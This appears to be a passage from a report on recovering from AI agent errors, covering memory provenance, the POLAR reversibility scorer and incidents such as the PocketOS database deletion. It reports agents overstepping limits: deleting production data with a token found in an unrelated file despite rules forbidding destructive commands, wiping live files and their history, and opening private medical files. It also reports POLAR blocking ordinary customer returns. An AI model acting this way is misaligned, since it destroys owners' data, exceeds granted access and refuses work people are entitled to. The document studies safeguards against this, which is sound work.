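Rolling back one conversation doesn't change the notes that other sessions will load, so long-term memory has to be repaired separately. Ding and colleagues want systems to record each note's provenance, meaning its source, the time, and how the agent derived it. For example, the note "This supplier bills in dollars" would include a link to the source list, the date, and a record that the agent inferred the currency. A person or program could then reopen the list and see that the inference was wrong.

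Provenance also lets the operator find notes that depend on the bad one. Suppose a later session used the wrong costs to write "this supplier has our cheapest chairs", and another then wrote "order chairs from this supplier first". If each note lists the notes it relied on, the software can follow the links and flag both. Deleting every flagged note would go too far, since some may also rest on good evidence. If the supplier is still the cheapest in pounds, the agent can keep the note and correct its source.

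The operator also needs to know which sessions loaded the note, because the agent may have set prices or sent emails in them. Ding and colleagues count a memory item as recoverable only if the operator can reverse both the notes derived from it and the decisions it affected. The harness can make this possible by recording in the action log which notes were in the context when the agent acted.

Versioning keeps the old text of a note when an agent changes it. If a note read "bills in pounds" and the price agent overwrote it, the operator can restore the old text. Restoring the whole memory to the day before the error would also recover the note, but it would delete everything the agent has correctly learned since. It could also bring back information that a customer had asked the shop to delete, so the software would have to repeat those deletions after the restore.

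Just deleting the bad note is risky if its source is still misleading, because the next session could read the same "USD" heading and write the same note again. The operator should replace the note with one stating that the supplier charges in pounds, regardless of the heading on its list.

Few agent systems provide rollback tools. In a June 2026 survey, Ding and colleagues classified 435 works on agents with lasting memory or related topics, and found that only 27 (6%) offered any kind of rollback. Those 27 include three kinds of rollback, so fewer may be able to undo a change to memory. The survey covers only a selection of the literature, and many of the works are benchmarks or theories that would not be expected to include a rollback tool. If a memory system has no rollback, an operator can still restore an ordinary backup of the notes, but this returns the whole memory to one date and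 doesn't show which notes depended on the bad one.

### Errors that survive deletion

A memory system often combines notes to save space and make them easier to search. Suppose it merges notes into weekly summaries, then merges those into monthly ones, and the note about the currency contributes to the sentence "margins on furniture improved in March". If the operator deletes the note, the sentence stays, and a search for "dollars" will not find that sentence.

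Ding and colleagues describe how a deleted record can survive in notes derived from it, and argue that the deletion should extend to those notes. The most reliable way to do this is to keep the original notes and rebuild each affected summary without the bad note. Here the software would rebuild one weekly and one monthly summary. If it had discarded the original notes to save space, the operator would have to correct the monthly summary by hand or delete it. Deleting it would also lose what it had retained from 19 good notes.

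Rebuilding the summaries can also go wrong, because a language model writes them. The model may leave out something the old summary included, or repeat the error if another note still contains it. The operator should compare the old and new versions and check the sentences that changed.

An error can also persist in a saved procedure. Some agents save instructions for tasks they have completed, such as "convert this supplier's list, then double the cost to set the price". Ding and colleagues warn that an agent may reuse a procedure from one successful run in a situation it doesn't fit. In this case even the original run had failed, but the agent had no sign of that when it saved the instructions. Deleting the note about the currency would leave the conversion step in the saved procedure.

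Provenance records can miss these cases because a model reads everything in its context when it writes a note but usually names only one or two sources. Software that follows only the named sources may overlook the procedure. Flagging everything written in sessions that loaded the bad note also includes many harmless notes, but it is still useful when there are few such sessions. If 12 sessions loaded the currency note and wrote 30 notes between them, a person can check all 30 faster than searching the whole memory, and the harness can withhold them from new sessions until the check is done.

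This search has to include copies in other agents' memories. If the price agent shares its notes with an agent that orders stock, the second agent may have rewritten the claim in its own notes without a link to the original. The harness should record every such transfer, as it does outward actions, so that it can identify which agents' memories to check.

An error is hardest to undo once a model has been trained on it. If the shop had trained a model on its agents' past runs, the wrong currency could influence the model's replies, and there would be no note to delete. If the shop had kept an earlier version of the model and a record of which runs were used in training, the operator could go back to that version or retrain without the affected runs.

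## Actions that cannot be undone

Correcting the price agent's memory stops it from sending more wrong emails, but the first 60 stay in the customers' inboxes. An irreversible action is one whose effect neither rollback nor compensation can adequately undo. Systems such as Atomix attach that label to a tool in advance, but whether an action is reversible can change over time. For example, a deleted file can be restored only while a separate backup exists.

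### By whom, until when, at what cost and to whose satisfaction

Whether an action can be adequately undone depends on who does the undoing, how long they have, how much money and effort they can spend, and who judges the result. An action is irreversible for a given person at a given time if that person cannot reach a state that the people affected accept as restored, or if doing so would take more money and effort than it is worth.

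Whether the £9 overpayment in the lamp refund can be undone can depend on who acts, what it costs and who judges the result. The shop cannot take the money back by itself, but the customer can return it. If recovering it takes £10 of staff time, the shop loses money by undoing the error. If the customer returns the money, the shop may consider the matter closed while the customer is still annoyed.

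In database research, Gray (1981) draws a related distinction between three kinds of action in a transaction. The system need not undo unprotected actions, such as operations on temporary files. It can and must undo protected actions if the transaction fails, but nobody can undo real actions. In *A Transaction Model*, Gray notes that actions on real entities have no undo-action that cancels them. In an interview with Dr. Dobb's, he gave the examples of drilling a hole in metal and firing a missile, both of which people can only compensate for.

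Many actions can be undone only because of the system around them. The database can undo the price agent's cuts because its log contains the old prices. It also logs the deletion of a row, but an agent with enough access can bypass the database and delete the disk that holds both the data and the log, which leaves no log entry.

The table applies the definition to five actions.

| Action | Who may be able to undo it | Until when | What remains |
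|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosing information | Whoever controls access to it | Until someone reads or copies it | The reader's knowledge |
| Sending a message | The sender, if the mail system can hold or recall it | Until the recipient reads it | The message and any correction |
| Making a payment | The recipient, or sometimes the bank | Until the bank's deadline, or while the recipient is willing and able to repay | Fees and two entries on the statement |
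| Drilling a hole in a metal sheet | Anyone who can replace the sheet | While a replacement is available | The cost of the new sheet |
| Deleting a backup | Anyone with another copy of the same data | While that copy exists | Nothing, if the copy is complete |

Whether an error can be undone also depends on what it affects. If an agent drills a hole in the wrong place, the operator can replace a sheet of steel, but a hole in an antique is permanent. If an agent discloses a password, the operator can make it useless by changing it, but nobody can change a patient's past diagnosis once it has been disclosed.

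Unlike most irreversible actions, deleting a backup may do no immediate harm. The live data remain, and the operator can make a new backup, but it will not contain older versions. The loss becomes apparent only when someone needs one of those versions.

### How POLAR scores reversibility

POLAR, the software by Kang and colleagues, turns its grades into numbers. The person who grades a tool also gives a weight *w* between 0 and 1 for their confidence in the entry. An action scores *w* if it has an exact inverse, or if its inverse depends on a condition that currently holds. If compensation involves a loss of size *l*, the score is *w*(1 − *l*). Everything else, including any effect outside the system, scores 0.

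Before the agent changes anything, POLAR looks for a sequence of steps that would reverse the proposed calls and gives that sequence the score of its lowest-scoring step. It refuses the calls if the score is below 0.80 or if it finds no complete sequence. For example, an action with a weight of 0.95 and a loss of 0.1 scores 0.855 and goes ahead, but if the loss is 0.2, the action scores 0.76 and POLAR refuses it.

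POLAR accounts for cost through the size of the loss and for time through the conditions, but it checks the conditions only when the agent is about to act. If the agent books a hotel with free cancellation for 24 hours, the condition holds at booking but no longer holds if someone finds the error three days later. POLAR also never carries out the reversal to see whether it works, so Kang and colleagues describe the sequence as a hypothesis.

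In the customer-service tests also used for the register of compensations, POLAR raised the average score compared with no safeguard in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. For the airline, the score rose by 0.11 to 0.18 with the four weaker models but fell with the two strongest. For the shop, it fell with five of the six models, including a drop from 0.455 to 0.213 with gpt-oss-120B.

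The shop's results probably suffered because POLAR treated returns and exchanges as effects on the outside world and blocked them. With gpt-oss-120B, it blocked 150 attempts to return delivered goods. Returning goods is a normal request, and an irreversible action can still be what the customer wants. The score does not measure whether anyone asked for the action or whether it is correct.

The airline results are also difficult to interpret. In a separate test with one model, Kang and colleagues restricted POLAR to exact inverses. The airline had none, so POLAR refused almost every change. The average score rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. The benefit may therefore come from stopping a weak agent from changing much. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that POLAR outperforms blanket refusal or measured how much harm it prevents.

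POLAR grades named tools, such as one that cancels a booking. But coding agents usually have a tool that can run any command, and a single grade cannot describe both listing a folder and deleting a database.

### PocketOS and the missing backups

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the company's production database, the one its customers were using. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was doing routine work in a test environment when it found that some login details did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a virtual disk at the hosting company Railway. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent Railway a single request, which deleted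 the volume in nine seconds.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. A model writes such an explanation after the event, so it may not describe what led to the request.

Accounts differ on whether the backups survived. Crane wrote on the Saturday that Railway kept them in the same volume, so they were deleted too, and that the newest copy he could restore was three months old. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that the deletion made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, even for customers who have not set up backups.

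The outcome supports Railway on the main point, that a recent copy still existed. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane announced on the Sunday that Railway had recovered the data. Both sides told Leib that the recovery took 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive stepped in. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as "apparently in full". Abdelwahab also writes that the customer has all its data back, but does not specify which kind of backup Railway used.

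Some press reports got other details wrong. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) describes a 30-hour outage, but 30 hours was how long Crane had been waiting when he wrote his post. PocketOS got its data back about two days after the deletion. Mallett also attributes Cursor to Anthropic, and Leib attributes it to Railway, but neither company owned it.

A recent copy of the data existed all weekend, but Crane could not reach it, so he could not undo the deletion until Railway acted. The recovery came too late to help the rental firms on Saturday morning, when customers arrived to collect cars and the firms had no record of them.

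Crane spent that day helping the firms rebuild bookings from Stripe, calendars and email confirmations. These records were held outside the database, so the deletion did not affect them, and restoring the three-month-old backup could not bring them into line with the database. The restore created a new mismatch, because Stripe was still billing the newest customers, whose accounts no longer existed in the database.

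In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another Railway customer, docrocket-mad, described deleting part of a production database and everything in it. A reply on Railway's forum said the company could do nothing unless the customer had made or enabled backups. The customer then quoted Railway's article about PocketOS and asked Railway's engineers to look again. Whether a customer can undo a deletion may therefore depend on whether someone at the hosting company agrees to help.

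### Losing the files and their history together

In September 2026, TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reported a similar loss on a developer's own computer. The developer had asked Claude Code to repair a collection of software, working only on copies. Ten of the 11 repairs went well. The last involved clearing out an old test folder that contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but point to another location. The clean-up followed them to the developer's live files.

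The agent deleted about 55,550 files in less than two minutes, of which 48,218 were live. It also deleted the copies and history that Git had stored, so Git could still list thousands of file names but not recover their contents. The developer had no copy on another machine. This account comes from a Reddit post that is no longer online, so its details are less certain than those of the PocketOS case.

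Git normally makes it easy to restore a deleted file. Here, the agent had access to both the files and their stored versions, and one clean-up removed both.

In both cases, the error was found quickly. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, and Claude Code told the developer that it had broken something. When an error is found this early, an operator can return to the last good state and lose almost no later work, provided a copy of that state exists.

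People can sometimes recreate what they have lost, but only with a great deal of work. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes how the Swedish edition of *The Challenge*, a competition show, lost a finished season. The backup had also failed. The production team lost months of work, but it could edit the season again because the raw footage survived. The newspaper Aftonbladet's sources blamed an AI agent, but the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor", so this may not have been an agent's error.

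### Information that an agent has read

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the agent opened the files.

Restoring a backup cannot undo an agent's reading of a private file, because reading does not change the file. Rolling the agent back removes what it read from its context, but the operator's logs and checkpoints may hold other copies. Keeping checkpoints for months helps the operator recover from errors found late, but it also leaves more copies to find and delete after a disclosure. Even if the operator deletes them all, the people whose information was disclosed have to trust that it did.

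The operator can still try to limit further harm. It can delete its copies, withdraw the agent's access and tell the owner of the files, who can warn the people affected. If a file contains a password, they can change it. Until the warning comes, nobody outside knows that there is anything to protect against, so late discovery does harm even though the action could never have been rolled back.

### Backups beyond the agent's permissions

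Crane argues that a copy in the same volume as the original is a snapshot and not a real backup, because one deletion removes both. A copy in another country is not a real backup either if a token on the agent's computer gives permission to delete it.

The operator should check every credential the agent could find, including those it is not supposed to use. The PocketOS token that the agent found had the widest access possible. Crane had created it to manage web domains, and he writes that Railway gave no warning that it could also delete volumes. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered narrower tokens, but acknowledges that its process for creating them did not make the right choice obvious.

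Railway's dashboard already let customers undo a deletion for 48 hours, but deletion requests sent directly by a program took effect at once. Railway has since applied the same 48-hour delay to those requests, and it now also delays deleting the backups.

Forty-eight hours would have been more than enough for PocketOS, but may not be for losses that are harder to notice. Customers notice a missing booking database within minutes, while a missing archive may go unnoticed until someone needs it at the end of the year. If such errors take a week on average to be found, and the time to discovery is exponentially distributed, only 1 − e^(−2/7), or 25%, of them are found within 48 hours.

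Backups also expire. According to Railway's *Backups*, the company keeps scheduled backups for days or months, depending on the schedule. As with checkpoints, the operator should keep a few much older copies, spaced further apart. Someone should also practise restoring them, because a broken backup may look like a working one until it is needed.

Independent backups protect data but cannot undo a payment, an email or a disclosure, so the operator also needs ways to stop such actions before they happen.

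### Approval by a person

Crane wants services to protect destructive operations with a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself. PocketOS had already told the agent, in its project rules, not to run destructive commands unless asked, but the agent ran one anyway. Instructions in a model's context influence what it does but cannot prevent it from acting, whereas a service can block a deletion until a person confirms it.

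Crane wants confirmations that an agent cannot complete. He suggests typing the name of the volume, but an agent can do that as easily as a person. A code sent to the owner's phone would meet his condition, as long as the agent cannot read the phone's messages. The service also has to require confirmation however a deletion is requested. Railway's dashboard required it before deleting a project, but the PocketOS agent did not use the dashboard.

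The main objection to having a person approve these actions is that people stop reading requests when nearly all of them are fine. POLAR blocked 1,745 calls in a test with 2,700 attempted runs, or about two for every three runs. If a shop sent 200 such calls a day to an employee instead of refusing them, reading each one properly for a minute would take three hours and 20 minutes. Clicking "approve" after five seconds would take about 17 minutes in total, and on most days the result would be the same.

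The operator can reduce the number of approval requests by making more actions reversible. A deletion that takes effect after 48 hours may need no approval, because the owner can cancel it before then. The remaining requests should include what the agent may have overlooked. Unlike "Delete volume?", a message such as "This volume holds the live database, and your newest separate backup is three months old" would give an employee a reason to stop.

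Software can also mistake a different request for approval. POLAR has an optional mode that asks for consent before an irreversible action. It first searches the customer's last three messages for words such as "yes", "ok" or "please", and rejects a match if it finds a negative such as "not" or "stop". Under this rule, "please check my booking" may count as consent to cancelling it. Kang and colleagues have not validated this check, and they withhold the mode's results because their records conflict.

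### When the labels are wrong

Asking only about irreversible actions fails if the software doesn't recognise them. In the PocketOS case, the agent apparently mistook a production volume for one in the test environment. In the case of the 48,218 files, the agent mistook pointers for ordinary folders. POLAR may likewise approve an irreversible call if the person who grades the tool lists a way to reverse its action but forgets that it also sends an email.

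An agent can treat every action without a label as irreversible. POLAR does this by refusing any change for which it finds no complete reversal. This approach prevents some mistakes but leads to more refusals or requests for approval.

Before deleting data, the software can also work out exactly what the command affects, following any pointers, and look for a copy made within the last day that the agent cannot delete. If it finds one, the deletion goes ahead; otherwise, it asks a person. This check would have caught both deletions, since Crane knew of no separate copy newer than three months and the developer had none at all. The check has to run in the storage system or at the hosting company, because an agent that can run any command can get around a check in its own harness.

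The check requires the operator to decide in advance what counts as a good enough copy. Yesterday's version of a price list may do, but losing a day of data from a booking system could leave customers arriving to find no record of their reservations, as happened on the Saturday after the PocketOS deletion.

### Limits on amount and speed

A limit can contain an error that every label and reviewer has missed. If an agent can give refunds of at most *r* pounds a day, an error that lasts *t* days costs at most *rt* pounds in refunds. Suppose the shop can afford to lose *B* pounds. If detection latency is exponentially distributed with mean *L*, the chance that an error lasts longer than *L* ln(1/*ε*) is *ε*. The shop can therefore keep the chance of losing more than *B* to at most *ε* by setting

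*r* = *B*/(*L* ln(1/*ε*)).

If the shop can afford to lose £1,000, errors take three days on average to find and *ε* is 1%, the limit is 1,000/(3 × 4.61), or about £72 a day. If the shop found errors in half the time, the limit could be twice as high. A shop that normally refunds £500 a day would have to find errors sooner, accept a larger loss or have a person approve refunds above the limit.

Rate limits give people time to react. In one clean-up, Claude Code deleted more than 500 files a second. At 1,000 files an hour, the clean-up would have taken over two days, and the developer would probably have noticed before losing most of the live files. But deleting the roughly 7,300 files that the agent was supposed to remove would also have taken more than seven hours.

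A useful limit counts what the action affects, such as records, money or people. PocketOS lost its database through a single request, so a limit on the number of requests would not have prevented this. To reduce disclosures, the operator can limit how many confidential records an agent may open, though even one may be too many.

Many small reversible actions can also add up to an irreversible result. POLAR scores a sequence by its worst step, so 300 price changes get the same score as one. If each change had an independent 99% chance of being successfully reversed, the chance of reversing all 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. POLAR adds up the losses over all the steps, but it uses the total to choose the way of undoing them that loses the least, not to decide whether to refuse.

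Operators can limit an agent's actions over several periods. An agent that deletes 900 files an hour stays under an hourly limit of 1,000 but removes 21,600 a day, which a daily limit would catch. Counting actions works less well when different kinds of action combine. An agent might delete an old backup on Monday because the live data are intact, then delete the live data on Tuesday because it believes there is a backup. Each deletion seems reversible when the agent makes it. To prevent this, the storage system has to count the remaining copies and require a person's approval before it deletes the last one.
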